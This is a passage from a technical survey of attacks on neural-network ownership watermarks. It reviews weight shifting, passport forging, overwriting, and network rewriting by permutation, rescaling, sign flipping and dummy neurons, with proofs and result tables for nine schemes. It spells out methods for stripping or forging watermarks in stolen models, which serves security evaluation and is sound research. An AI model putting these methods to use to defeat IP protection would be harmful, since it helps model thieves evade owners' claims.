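| Knockoff Nets | Trains a new network on unrelated images that the stolen model labels | Removed on CIFAR-10; no accurate copy on ImageNet | Removed on CIFAR-10; no accurate copy on ImageNet |

Reordering neurons also removed DeepSigns, at almost no cost.

The three attacks that train a separate network defeat a white-box mark almost by definition, because the marked weights never enter the new network. Lukas and colleagues point out that Uchida and colleagues' extraction procedure is undefined for a layer of a different shape. These attacks should defeat all nine schemes, since none of them trains the model to pass on its hidden message through its answers.

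These attacks need more computing and data than fine-tuning, but are still affordable. Lukas and colleagues priced computing at 43 cents per processor hour. At that rate, training the ImageNet model from scratch cost about $43, while transfer learning took 23 hours and cost about $10. On CIFAR-10, transfer learning needed roughly 5,000 unlabelled images and retraining needed 20,000, but on ImageNet both needed at least 500,000. A thief who already has that many suitable images mainly avoids the work of labelling them by stealing a model. The best attack on either white-box scheme reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by at most two on ImageNet.

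### Reversing the average filter

Weight shifting was the only attack on the stolen weights themselves that removed Uchida and colleagues' mark. Lukas and colleagues designed it for this scheme. The attacker replaces every filter W_i in every convolutional layer with

$$W_i' = W_i - \lambda_1 \bar{W} - \lambda_2 A$$

where W̄ is the average of the layer's filters, A is random noise, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the size of the two changes. The attacker then fine-tunes the model to restore its accuracy, for ten epochs on CIFAR-10 and five on ImageNet. The attacker has to know what kind of scheme the owner used, but not which layer holds the message, because the change affects all of them.

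Without the noise, the new average is (1 − λ₁) times the old one. For example, a layer with the filters (0.6, −0.2, 0.4) and (0.2, −0.6, 0) has the average (0.4, −0.4, 0.2). With λ₁ = 1.5, the attacker subtracts (0.6, −0.6, 0.3) from both filters, and the average becomes (−0.2, 0.2, −0.1). Every weighted sum the owner computes from the average changes sign, so every bit flips.

This makes the ImageNet result less conclusive. Lukas and colleagues used λ₁ = 1.3 and no noise, so the BER must have been 100% just before fine-tuning. They counted a mark as removed if too few bits matched, even if none did, but an owner who also checks for an inverted signature would recognise one. Fine-tuning may then have scrambled the bits, since the sums were only 0.3 times as far from zero as before, but five epochs may not have been enough. An attacker could avoid the problem by setting λ₁ to 1, which makes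 the average zero and lets fine-tuning determine the signs.

The location of the mark may also have helped the attacker. The marked layers had 432 weights on CIFAR-10 and 9,408 on ImageNet, which matches the first convolutional layers of the two networks. Averaging their filters leaves only 27 and 147 numbers, compared with 576 in most of Uchida and colleagues' experiments, so there was less room for a message. A first layer also has an advantage for the owner, because its incoming channels are the colours of the image and there is no earlier layer whose neurons an attacker could reorder.

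Tests by Lukas and colleagues support Uchida and colleagues' claims about ordinary fine-tuning and pruning. In the same tests, overwriting did not remove Uchida's watermark, which seems to contradict Wang and Kerschbaum. The removal criterion may explain part of the difference, because Lukas and colleagues counted the watermark as removed only when its bit error rate reached about 42%.

DeepSigns reported no wrong bits after any of its own attacks, so its removal contradicts the original results more directly. The main reason for the difference is probably that the attacks were new. Weight shifting changes the filters throughout the network, and fine-tuning can keep the final answers right without restoring the original hidden activations. The ImageNet result also depends on a modified version of the scheme. Training became unstable when Lukas and colleagues marked several classes, so they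 put 100 bits into a single class and alternated between ordinary training and embedding.

### Rival passports from a small share of the data

*Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested the main claim for passports, which was that they prevent forging. Chen and Tian's group is not the one that designed Lottery Verification.

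The attacker has the model's filters and, in most tests, up to 10% of the training data, but not its passports. The normalisation layers that depend on a passport have no scales or shifts of their own, so the attacker can see where they are. The attacker replaces them with ordinary normalisation layers whose scales start at 1 and shifts at 0, then trains these scales and shifts on the task without changing the filters.

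Training the scales directly works poorly with little data. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the tendency that Fan and colleagues had described, in which scales rarely cross zero during training. Their remedy is to pass the scales through a small trainable block:

$$\gamma'' = W_2^{T}\, g(W_1^{T}\gamma + b_1) + b_2 + \gamma$$

Here γ is the list of all the scales in a layer, g is the same variant of ReLU that Passport-aware Normalization uses, and W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are the block's weights and biases. For C scales, the block has C/8 hidden neurons. The model uses the block's output, γ″, as its scales. Since the block receives no image, γ″ is the same for every input, and the attacker can store it as ordinary numbers after training. The block therefore makes no new scales possible and only helps training find good ones, because changing one of its weights moves many scales at once.

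Chen and colleagues compared this shared block with direct training and with a separate block for each scale. The figures are accuracies:

| Model and attacker's data | Genuine passport | Direct training | Separate blocks | Shared block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet on CIFAR-10, 5,000 images (10%) | 90.20% | 83.62% | 87.30% | 88.16% |
| AlexNet on CIFAR-10, 1,000 images (2%) | 90.20% | 64.82% | 63.71% | 84.22% |
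| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, 5,000 images (10%) | 75.05% | 70.73% | 70.51% | 73.26% |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, 1,000 images (2%) | 75.05% | 53.91% | 68.44% | 70.12% |

The attacker doesn't need the owner's training images either. In another test, the owner trained a ResNet-18 on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images and the attacker used the other 10,000. Accuracy was 92.17% with the forged passport and 93.12% with the genuine one, though the forged passport's accuracy fell to 85.67% when the attacker had only 2,000 images. The attack was weaker on Caltech-256, a harder collection with few images per category. With passports in the last ten layers, it reduced accuracy from 55.43% to 47.85%.

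These results undermine the main argument for passports. Fan and colleagues assumed that a forged passport would always reduce accuracy noticeably, as their own forgeries did. Chen and colleagues' shared block came within 2.1 points of the genuine accuracy with AlexNet and within 2.7 with ResNet-18, using a tenth of the data. Both gaps are within the limits Fan and colleagues set for accepting a passport. The results differ because Chen and colleagues' attack was better, since the attacker knew no more than before and the criterion was the same.

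Forging leaves the original mark in place, so the owner's passport still works. But the owner can no longer argue that only the true owner could have a working passport, so a judge would need other evidence, such as proof of which claim is older.

One gap in the forgeries is that the algorithm finds only the scales and shifts, whereas a forger would have to present a passport that produces them. Finding such a passport means solving a set of linear equations, because each scale is the average of a fixed filter's response to the passport. This should usually be possible if a layer has at least as many incoming channels as filters, but an exact solution is unlikely in a first layer with three colour channels and 64 filters.

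The other gap is that the forged signature is an arbitrary string of bits rather than, say, the forger's name, because the attacker trains only for accuracy and doesn't choose the signs. The string also tends to resemble the owner's. Chen and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten different numbers of passport layers, and between 25% and 50% of the signs differed from the owner's. In seven of the ten cases the share was below 46.26%, the threshold at which Yan and colleagues would still recognise DeepIPR's signature. The filters evidently tend towards particular signs, as the designers had hoped. In the test with separate images, by contrast, about 92% of the signs differed, which is also suspicious because an unrelated signature would differ in about half.

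Chen and colleagues name both DeepIPR and Passport-aware Normalization as targets, but they describe the protected models with DeepIPR's formula and give no separate results for Passport-aware Normalization. The attack should work on that scheme too, because it discards the passport computation and trains the scales directly, though a forger would also have to construct the scheme's two small layers.

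They then adapted the attack to three schemes without passports. The attacker chose a new signature and trained a shared block together with the marked weights or features, again with 10% of the data:

| Scheme | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | New signature's BER | Bits that differ between the two signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy Residuals | 54.98% | 54.37% | 0% | 49.22% |
| DeepSigns | 91.30% | 91.15% | 0% | 37.5% |
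| Uchida et al. | 90.11% | 89.77% | 0% | 45.31% |

This attack changes the model, so it is closer to overwriting, although Chen and colleagues call it an ambiguity attack. The change matters most for Greedy Residuals. That scheme has no key, so a layer that gives the attacker's string can no longer give the owner's.

### Overwriting with increasing strength

Yao and colleagues compared their own scheme, NeuralMark, with Greedy Residuals (which they call GreedyMark) and Uchida and colleagues' method (which they call VanillaMark). In NeuralMark, a hash function turns the owner's secret key into a 256-bit watermark. The owner repeats the watermark along a layer's weights and keeps only the weights that line up with a 1. After four rounds of this filtering, roughly one weight in sixteen remains to carry the message. An attacker with a different key selects mostly different weights, so embedding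 a new message does less damage to the old one.

The attacker knows which layer holds the mark, has the original training data and can train for 100 epochs. Yao and colleagues call this limited computing power, but it is half the length of the original training. The attacker embeds a new message while adapting the model to a new task. The table shows results for ResNet-18 models adapted from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, with the published shares of matching bits converted to BER. Strength is the weight λ of the attacker's watermark loss, and the figures in brackets are accuracies on the new task.

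| Strength λ | Learning rate | Uchida et al. | Greedy Residuals | NeuralMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0% (93.30%) | 51.2% (93.45%) | 0% (93.65%) |
| 100 | 0.001 | 5.5% (92.95%) | 45.7% (93.18%) | 0% (93.53%) |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 46.1% (92.89%) | 50.4% (92.85%) | 0% (93.09%) |
| 1 | 0.005 | 27.0% (92.17%) | 50.0% (92.13%) | 0.4% (91.76%) |
| 1 | 0.01 | 37.9% (91.79%) | 50.4% (91.53%) | 7.8% (91.58%) |
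| 1 | 0.1 | 52.7% (79.68%) | 46.9% (72.42%) | 49.2% (75.20%) |

Greedy Residuals failed even against the weakest attack. Adapting the model to the new task can't be the cause, because every bit survived when Yao and colleagues only adapted the model, at the same learning rate. The likely cause is the lack of a key, as in Chen and colleagues' test. The result contradicts Yan and colleagues' 2022 scorecard, which listed only Uchida and colleagues' scheme as defeated by overwriting. The findings may differ because Yao and colleagues' attacker knew where to write.

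Whether Uchida and colleagues' watermark survives depends on the strength of the attack and on the criterion. Yao and colleagues count a mark as lost if more than about 11.7% of the bits are wrong, a limit they derived so that a forged NeuralMark watermark would have less than one chance in 2<sup>128</sup> of passing. At a learning rate of 0.005, 27% of the old message's bits are wrong, which exceeds that limit but not the limit of about 35% that keeps false alarms to one in a million. At a learning rate of 0.01, the mark fails the 35% limit too but still passes the 43.86% limit that Yan and colleagues published. At λ = 1,000, it fails all three limits from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. In the opposite direction, the BER was 42.6%, just within the 43.86% limit.

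The high learning rates also make it harder to tell what destroyed the message. Yao and colleagues' only test of Uchida and colleagues' method without overwriting used a rate of 0.001, so fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the damage at 0.005 and 0.01. The comparison at different values of λ avoids this problem and shows that an attacker can overwrite the 2017 mark with little loss of accuracy by making the new message strong enough. Uchida and colleagues did not report varying that strength.

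In the forging tests, Yao and colleagues kept the model's weights fixed and trained a key that extracted a false signature, with every bit correct, from a model marked with Uchida and colleagues' method. This confirms what Fan and colleagues found in 2019. Greedy Residuals has no key to train, so Yao and colleagues compared ten random strings with the embedded one. About half the bits matched, as expected by chance, so the test provides little evidence about how the method would withstand a more inventive forger. The result is also consistent with Chen and colleagues' successful attack, because their attacker changed the weights.

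Two further results go against the designers' expectations:

- **Pruning.** Greedy Residuals was less resistant than Uchida and colleagues' method, although its owner reads only large weights, which pruning normally spares. Yao and colleagues removed weights at random, so the large ones had no protection.
- **Fine-tuning one layer.** When Yao and colleagues trained only the marked layer and the final classifier, the BER of Uchida and colleagues' method rose to 14.1% on the way from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 89.35%, about four points lower than after fine-tuning the whole model. They concluded that such attacks fail, but by their own 11.7% limit this one had removed the mark.

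Yao and colleagues have a stake in NeuralMark, so its lead over the others calls for some caution. They chose the attacks, and their overwriting attack is the kind that NeuralMark's filter is built to resist. They did not report trying weight shifting, which changes every filter in a layer and doesn't depend on guessing which weights matter. The 2026 version of their paper also assumes that a fully trusted third party does the verification. The failures of the two older schemes are more credible, because Fan and colleagues had already forged keys for one and Chen and colleagues had written a new signature into the other.

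### The schemes that nobody has retested

None of these studies covers RIGA, IPR-GAN, Lottery Verification or IPR-IC, and no other independent group seems to have retested them by retraining, overwriting or forging. The independent evidence on DeepIPR and Passport-aware Normalization is mostly about forging. Passport-aware Normalization did fine-tune DeepIPR models, but it proposes a competing method.

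Some of the attacks could plausibly work on the untested schemes. Chen and colleagues discarded all the scales in classifiers, trained new ones on a small amount of data and recovered nearly all the accuracy, with a quarter to four-fifths of the signs changed on CIFAR-10. A thief could do the same to an image generator watermarked with IPR-GAN. Ong and colleagues considered the signs of its scales hard to change without ruining the images, however, and generators may tolerate such changes less well than classifiers.

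RIGA marks a convolutional layer using averaged filter weights, which weight shifting alters. The effect is hard to predict because RIGA's extractor is a trained network rather than a single matrix, so reversing the averages wouldn't simply flip every bit. For Lottery Verification, the obvious test is to let the removed weights become nonzero again during fine-tuning and then remove a different set.

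## Proofs that a network can be rewritten without changing its output

An attacker can change a network's weights, or even its number of neurons, without changing its output for any input. The result is called a functionally equivalent model.

Yan and colleagues built two attacks from such changes. The first, in 2022, used permutation, positive rescaling and sign flipping, which they call LayerShuffle, NeuronScale and SignFlip. The second, in 2023, added dummy neurons. Each change relies on an identity that can be proved in a line or two of algebra, and these identities can also be used to predict which extraction rules should fail.

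### One function, five networks

Consider a network with one input, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) + 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

The hidden neurons have incoming weights 2 and −1 and outgoing weights 3 and 4. For x = 1 the output is 6, and for x = −1 it is 4. Suppose the owner's mark is in the incoming weights (2, −1), and the secret key has rows (1, −1) and (1, 1). The weighted sums are 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1. Both are positive, so the owner reads the bits 1, 1.

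All the networks in this table compute the same function:

| Rewriting | Network | Incoming weights | Weighted sums | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3·ReLU(2x) + 4·ReLU(−x) | (2, −1) | 3, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Neurons swapped | 4·ReLU(−x) + 3·ReLU(2x) | (−1, 2) | −3, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Second neuron rescaled by 10 | 3·ReLU(2x) + 0.4·ReLU(−10x) | (2, −10) | 12, −8 | 1, 0 |
| First neuron's sign flipped | 3·ReLU(−1·(−2x)) + 4·ReLU(−x) | (−2, −1) | −1, −3 | 0, 0 |
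| Two neurons added | 3·ReLU(2x) + 4·ReLU(−x) + 7·ReLU(5x) − 7·ReLU(5x) | (2, −1, 5, 5) | Undefined | None |

The proofs for larger networks need some notation. Let neuron i of a hidden layer have the activation h_i = φ(w_i·x + b_i), where w_i is its list of incoming weights, b_i its bias and φ the activation function. Neuron j of the next layer then receives the sum

$$z_j = \sum_i v_{ji}\,h_i + c_j$$

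where v_ji is the weight from neuron i to neuron j, and c_j is the receiving neuron's bias. In a network without shortcuts between layers, the hidden layer affects the output only through these sums. A rewriting that leaves every z_j unchanged therefore leaves the output unchanged too. The same proofs work for convolutional layers, with filters in place of single weights.

### Permutation

The attacker chooses a new order p, in which old neuron p(i) moves to position i. Its incoming weights, bias and normalisation parameters move with it, and so do its outgoing weights. The next layer then receives

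$$z'_j = \sum_i v_{j,p(i)}\,h_{p(i)} + c_j = \sum_i v_{ji}\,h_i + c_j = z_j$$

because the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. The proof works for any activation function. A layer of 64 filters has 64! possible orders, or about 10<sup>89</sup>.

### Positive rescaling

For any positive number λ, ReLU satisfies

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda a) = \max(0, \lambda a) = \lambda \max(0, a) = \lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a)$$

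The attacker can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by λ and divide its outgoing weights by λ:

$$\frac{v}{\lambda}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\lambda(w \cdot x + b)\big) = v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$$

In the example, at x = −1, the second neuron's activation rises from 1 to 10, but its outgoing weight falls from 4 to 0.4, so it still contributes 4 to the output. The factor must be positive because ReLU(−a) is nonzero only when ReLU(a) is zero. Positive rescaling also works for variants such as leaky ReLU, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero.

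Sigmoid doesn't allow rescaling, because a factor applied before the function doesn't come out as the same factor afterwards. Its value at 2 is 0.88, while twice its value at 1 is 1.46. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this limit, but they list tanh among the functions their attack can handle. Tanh doesn't allow rescaling either, since tanh(2) is 0.96 while 2·tanh(1) is 1.52.

A batch normalisation layer partly removes this limit. With a = w·x + b for the signal that enters the layer,

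$$\gamma\,\frac{\lambda a - \lambda\mu}{\lambda\sigma} + \beta = \gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

An attacker can rescale a filter without changing anything after the normalisation by multiplying the incoming weights, the bias, and the stored mean and standard deviation by the same λ. This works even if a sigmoid comes next.

### Sign flipping through a normalisation layer

To flip a neuron's sign, the attacker reverses the signs of its incoming weights, its bias, the stored mean μ and the scale γ. The standard deviation σ and the shift β stay as they were:

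$$(-\gamma)\,\frac{-a-(-\mu)}{\sigma} + \beta = \gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

The two minus signs cancel before the signal reaches the activation function, so the flip works with any activation function and the outgoing weights stay the same. In the example, a normalisation layer with μ = 0, σ = 1, γ = 1 and β = 0 initially leaves its input unchanged. After the flip, the first neuron has an incoming weight of −2 and a scale of −1, which together still give 2x.

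An attacker can flip any set of neurons this way, so he can choose the signs instead of flipping them at random. Yan and colleagues point out that this lets him overwrite the watermark with his own signature, which he can easily encode in the signs of a layer's scales. This undermines the protection that Ong and colleagues claimed for IPR-GAN, because flipped signs don't harm the images if the attacker also reverses the matching filters, biases and means.

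Group normalisation restricts the attacker because it computes one mean and one standard deviation for a whole group of channels each time the model runs. The mean changes sign only if the attacker flips every channel in the group. Rescaling must use the same factor for every channel in a group, and permutation must keep each group's members together. Layer normalisation treats the whole layer as a single group, so the attacker can flip either all the signs or none. If the signature consists of those signs, flipping them all inverts every bit, and the owner can easily reverse this.

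With tanh activations, an attacker can flip signs without a normalisation layer. Because tanh(−a) = −tanh(a), flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The appendix of the 2022 paper misprints this property as tanh(x) = tanh(−x), but the main text correctly describes tanh as an odd function.

### Dummy neurons

Permutation, rescaling and sign flipping keep the number of neurons the same. Adding dummy neurons enlarges a layer without changing its contribution to the next. Yan and colleagues construct dummy neurons in three ways, which they call NeuronZero, NeuronClique and NeuronSplit.

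**Zero weights.** A neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero adds nothing to any z_j, whatever its activation. Setting a neuron's incoming weights and bias to zero has the same effect if the activation function maps zero to zero. ReLU does, but sigmoid gives 0.5.

**A group that cancels out.** The attacker adds two or more neurons with identical incoming weights and biases, so they all have the same activation g. If their outgoing weights to each neuron of the next layer sum to zero, their joint contribution is

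$$\sum_k v_{jk}\,g = g \sum_k v_{jk} = 0$$

The attacker can choose all but one of the outgoing weights freely and set the last to minus the sum of the others. In the example, both added neurons have an incoming weight of 5, and their outgoing weights are 7 and −7.

**A split neuron.** The attacker replaces a neuron with several copies that have the same incoming weights and bias. If the copies' outgoing weights sum to the original outgoing weight v, then

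$$\sum_k v_k\,h = h \sum_k v_k = v\,h$$

For instance, 3·ReLU(2x) can become ReLU(2x) + 2·ReLU(2x).

The last two constructions work for any activation function, but equal incoming weights are easy to spot. Yan and colleagues therefore combine them with rescaling. For example, 7·ReLU(5x) − 7·ReLU(5x) becomes 7·ReLU(5x) − 3.5·ReLU(10x), which is still zero for every x. They also add groups of neurons from the last hidden layer back to the first. Each new group gives the neurons already added further on new incoming weights, which can all be different. The new group's contributions to each of those neurons cancel out, so those neurons keep equal activations despite their unequal weights.

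An attacker can also make the filters larger. Surrounding a 3 × 3 filter with zeros gives a 5 × 5 filter that computes the same result if the attacker also pads the layer's input. To avoid conspicuous zeros, the attacker splits a neuron of the previous layer into two copies with equal activations. The outer ring of the next layer's filters can then hold arbitrary values for one copy and the negatives of those values for the other, so the two rings cancel out.

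Adding neurons prevents most of the extraction procedures from running. If an owner marks a layer of 3 × 3 filters with 64 incoming channels, Uchida and colleagues' key is built to multiply 576 mean weights. One extra neuron in the previous layer raises the number of means to 585, so the key can no longer be multiplied by them. In slides for a conference talk, Yan and colleagues call this a "shape error".

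Enlarging the layer doesn't erase the watermark by itself. In the example, an owner who kept only the first two of the four weights would still read 1, 1, so the attacker also shuffles the enlarged layer. If the order becomes (−1, 5, 2, 5), the first two weights give −6 and 4, and the owner reads 0, 1.

### Does reordering remove Uchida and colleagues' mark?

The two research groups disagree about whether the 2017 watermark of Uchida and colleagues withstands permutation. Lukas and colleagues wrote that the scheme's averaging step deals with the arbitrary order of the filters, and found that reordering neurons removed only DeepSigns among the eleven schemes they tested. Yan and colleagues replied that calling the 2017 watermark permutation-invariant was incorrect and gave "a false sense of robustness".

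The answer depends on which layer's neurons the attacker reorders. Uchida and colleagues average the weights W_ijkl over the filters l, with k as the incoming channel. Reordering the marked layer's own filters changes only the order of the terms in that average:

$$\bar{W}'_{ijk} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_l W_{ijk\,p(l)} = \bar{W}_{ijk}$$

Reordering the neurons of the previous layer changes the order of the incoming channels, which the average keeps separate:

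$$\bar{W}'_{ijk} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_l W_{ij\,p(k)\,l} = \bar{W}_{ij\,p(k)}$$

The owner then multiplies each block of means by numbers in the key that belong to a different channel.

Suppose the example network has a second layer of two neurons, with weights (3, 4) and (1, −2) from the two hidden neurons, and the owner has marked this layer instead. The average is (2, 1), and the same key gives the sums 1 and 3, so the bits are 1, 1. Swapping the second layer's two neurons leaves the average at (2, 1). If the attacker swaps the hidden neurons instead, the weights become (4, 3) and (−2, 1), and the average becomes (1, 2). The sums are then −1 and 3, so the owner reads 0, 1.

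Lukas and colleagues' result is plausible for the models they tested, because they appear to have put the watermark in the first convolutional layer, where an attacker has no earlier neurons to reorder. At most, an attacker could reorder the image's three colour channels, and the owner would have only six orders to try.

Their result doesn't apply to the layers that Uchida and colleagues marked, which were the second convolutional layers within blocks of a residual network. An attacker can freely reorder the neurons of the layer before. Yan and colleagues are right on this point, and in their experiments reordering alone made about half of the bits wrong.

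Yan and colleagues describe the average inconsistently, in some places as an average over the incoming channels. Their attack doesn't depend on which description is correct, because it reorders the neurons of every layer it can.

A mark in the first layer is safe only from permutation. If the attacker rescales the filters by different factors, their plain average becomes a weighted one. In the two-layer example, multiplying the second layer's first neuron by 10 changes the average from (2, 1) to (15.5, 19), and the bits again become 0, 1. Yan and colleagues drew their factors from the powers of two between 1 and 65,536, so a few filters would dominate the average.

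### What each extraction rule should withstand

These predictions follow from the identities and the extraction rules. "Fails" means that the rewriting can change the bits the owner reads, even if it makes fewer than half of them wrong.

| Scheme | Permutation | Positive rescaling | Sign flipping | Dummy neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida et al. | Fails, except in a first layer | Fails | Fails | Cannot run; in a first layer, reads a shifted average |
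| RIGA | Fails, except in a first convolutional layer | Fails | Fails | Cannot run; in a first convolutional layer, reads a shifted average |
| Greedy Residuals | Fails | Mostly withstands in a first layer; otherwise fails | Fails | Runs, but reads the wrong weights |
| IPR-GAN | Fails | Withstands | Fails | Finds too many scales |
| Lottery Verification | Fails | Withstands | Withstands | Finds a larger grid |
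| DeepSigns | Fails | Fails | Depends on where the owner reads the activations | Cannot run |
| IPR-IC | Fails | Withstands | Fails | Finds too many numbers |
| DeepIPR | Fails | Fails | Fails | Cannot run |
| Passport-aware Normalization | Fails | Fails | Fails | Cannot run |

Permutation is the most general of the four because every scheme assigns some meaning to position. It has one weakness against schemes that read signs directly, because reordering bits doesn't change how many of them are ones. If a share q of the bits are ones, a random reordering makes an average share of 2q(1 − q) wrong. A message of all ones would therefore survive any reordering, but would be useless as a signature. The test message "this is my signature" has 77 ones among its 160 bits, so 49.9% of them would be wrong on average. Ong and colleagues' "EXAMPLE" has 20 ones among 56 bits, which gives 45.9%.

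IPR-GAN withstands rescaling because multiplying a scale by a positive number doesn't change its sign. Lottery Verification withstands both rescaling and sign flips because neither changes which weights are zero.

Greedy Residuals also reads signs, but only after choosing the largest values in each row. If all the weights in a row come from one filter, rescaling the filter multiplies them by the same factor, so the owner chooses the same values and their average keeps its sign. The choice and the sign can both change if a row spans two filters. They can also change if the mark is in a later layer, because rescaling the previous layer divides the weights within a filter by different factors.

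The passport schemes also use signs, but rescaling can defeat them because the owner computes those signs from a filter's weights. In the original example, rescaling the second hidden neuron changes the outgoing weights from (3, 4) to (3, 0.4). Suppose these are the weights of a passport-marked filter in the next layer, and the passport's two channels average 1 and −1. The attack then changes the computed scale from 3 − 4 = −1 to 3 − 0.4 = 2.6, which flips the bit from 0 to 1.

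The passports' accuracy test should fail as well. After a sign flip, the reversed filter gives the scale −γ and the shift −β. The two reversals in the first term cancel, leaving

$$\gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sigma} - \beta$$

where the next layer expects +β. In DeepIPR, permutation and rescaling do their damage one layer later, where the passport no longer matches the reordered or divided weights. Passport-aware Normalization should fail even sooner, because its two small trained layers expect the filters' responses in their original order and size.

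Only rewriting the marked layer can affect DeepSigns, because rewriting earlier layers does not change the marked layer's activations. Sign flipping reverses the signal between the convolution and the normalisation, but not after the normalisation. Yan and colleagues assume that the owner reads the activations straight after the convolution, where a flip changes the message. An owner who reads them after the normalisation and ReLU should see no difference.

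The hidden state in IPR-IC needs a separate proof, because an LSTM feeds it back into itself. Each unit has a memory value c, which combines its previous value with a new candidate that has passed through tanh. The unit's hidden state is tanh(c) times an output gate. To flip a unit's sign, the attacker negates the weights and bias that produce the candidate, along with the memory's starting value. The candidate, the memory and the hidden state then all change sign. The attacker also negates every weight that carries this hidden state onwards, including those that feed it back, so the gates and the caption stay the same. If the model adds a secret key to the hidden state, the attacker must also negate the key's entry for that unit. Rescaling a unit fails because tanh(c) does not scale in proportion to c.

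### Shortcuts between layers

In a residual network, a shortcut adds a block's input to its output, so the neurons in both have to correspond. Yan and colleagues therefore give the block's last layer and the shortcut the same neuron order and scaling factors. If the shortcut passes its input on unchanged, whatever produced that input must share them too. Layers inside a block can still have any order, and sign flips need no coordination because their effect ends at the normalisation layer. Inception networks are easier to rewrite because they place the outputs of parallel branches side by side instead of adding them, so the attacker only has to adjust the outgoing weights to match.

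The identities are exact for real numbers, but computers round, so adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits of a sum. Multiplying or dividing by a power of two normally causes no rounding, which makes Yan and colleagues' scaling factors, which are powers of two, a convenient choice.

### Unchanged output does not mean a lost message

The proofs establish that the thief keeps a working model, but they don't guarantee that a particular rewriting changes any watermark bits. Rescaling both neurons in the example by 10 gives the incoming weights (20, −10), and the owner still reads 1, 1. Experiments are needed to measure how often random rewritings push the error rate past a scheme's threshold.

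The proofs also do not show that the message is unrecoverable, because the attacker's steps are reversible. Swapping the two neurons back restores the weights (2, −1), and dividing −10 by 10 restores the second weight after rescaling. The owner must first find out which steps the attacker took, and that depends on what the owner has kept for comparison with the suspect model.

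## Experiments that rewrite all nine watermarked models

Yan and colleagues at Fudan University in China attacked all nine schemes twice. In 2022 they rewrote marked models by permutation, rescaling and sign flipping, which left about half of the bits in every signature wrong. In 2023 they added dummy neurons, and eight of the nine extraction procedures could no longer run. The 2022 result is strong evidence that the original procedures fail against a thief who rewrites the whole network. The 2023 result is harder to interpret, because a procedure that stops at a layer of the wrong size can't show whether the message in that layer is intact.

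### The marked models

For each scheme, Yan and colleagues ran the designers' published code with its original settings. Before the attack, every signature had a BER of zero.

The 2022 attack goes through the network layer by layer, randomly reordering the neurons and applying a random scaling factor and a random sign to each one. The attacker doesn't have to know which layer holds the mark, or even whether there is one. The attack takes a few matrix multiplications, and the group ran its experiments on a single consumer graphics card.

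| Scheme | Marked model | Data | Score before and after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida et al. | Wide residual network | CIFAR-10 | 91.55% |
| DeepSigns | Wide residual network | CIFAR-10 | 89.94% |
| Passport-aware Normalization | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 74.78% |
| DeepIPR | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 67.94% |
| RIGA | Inception-V3 | CelebA (photographs of faces) | 95.90% |
| Greedy Residuals | ResNet-18 | Caltech-256 | 55.05% |
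| IPR-GAN | DCGAN | CUB-200 (photographs of birds) | Fréchet distance 54.33 |
| Lottery Verification | ResNet-18 or ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100 | 66.40% |
| IPR-IC | ResNet-50 with an LSTM | MS-COCO | BLEU-1 72.06 |

BLEU-1 measures how many of a caption's words also occur in captions written by people. Each of the nine scores was the same to two decimal places before and after the attack. The proofs already guarantee this for exact arithmetic, so the scores mainly confirm that the group implemented the rewritings correctly and that rounding errors did not visibly reduce performance.

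### Permutation, rescaling and sign flipping

The next table gives the BER after each rewriting alone and after all three together. The last column lists the decision thresholds from the 2023 paper. Figures in bold are below the threshold, which means the mark survived.

| Scheme | Rescaling | Permutation | Sign flipping | All three | Decision threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uchida et al. | 46.88% | 54.38% | 66.25% | 50.63% | 43.86% |
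| DeepSigns | 47.50% | 51.88% | 59.38% | 50.63% | 42.68% |
| Passport-aware Normalization | **22.05%** | 50.54% | **44.77%** | 51.73% | 45.79% |
| DeepIPR | 48.28% | 50.43% | 50.00% | 52.15% | 46.26% |
| RIGA | 44.18% | **33.66%** | 52.03% | 49.78% | 42.74% |
| Greedy Residuals | **2.73%** | 47.66% | 51.95% | 52.34% | 43.77% |
| IPR-GAN | **0%** | 46.88% | 50.00% | 52.46% | 41.96% |
| Lottery Verification | **0%** | 48.39% | **0%** | 48.39% | 34.50% |
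| IPR-IC | **0%** | 48.13% | 50.00% | 51.25% | 46.22% |

With all three rewritings, the BER lies between 48.39% and 52.46%, and for every scheme it is at least five points above the threshold. Permutation is the most effective of the three and alone defeats every scheme except RIGA. Rescaling alone defeats only four.

Most of the exceptions are expected from the algebra. Rescaling produced no errors in IPR-GAN, IPR-IC or Lottery Verification. Sign flipping also produced none in Lottery Verification, and its BER is the same after all three rewritings as after permutation alone, which is consistent with the other two having no effect.

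Greedy Residuals should mostly withstand rescaling when the mark is in the first convolutional layer, which is where the group put it. The 2.73% corresponds to seven wrong bits out of 256, probably from rows of pooled weights that straddle two filters. An owner who compares the bits with a stored copy would still easily see the match, but seven errors would make the RSA decryption that is supposed to tie the string to a person fail.

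For schemes that read signs directly, a random reordering of "this is my signature" should make 49.9% of the bits wrong on average. The measured rates were 46.88% for IPR-GAN and 48.13% for IPR-IC. If the message has 160 bits, chance moves the rate by about four percentage points in either direction, so both results are consistent with random reordering.

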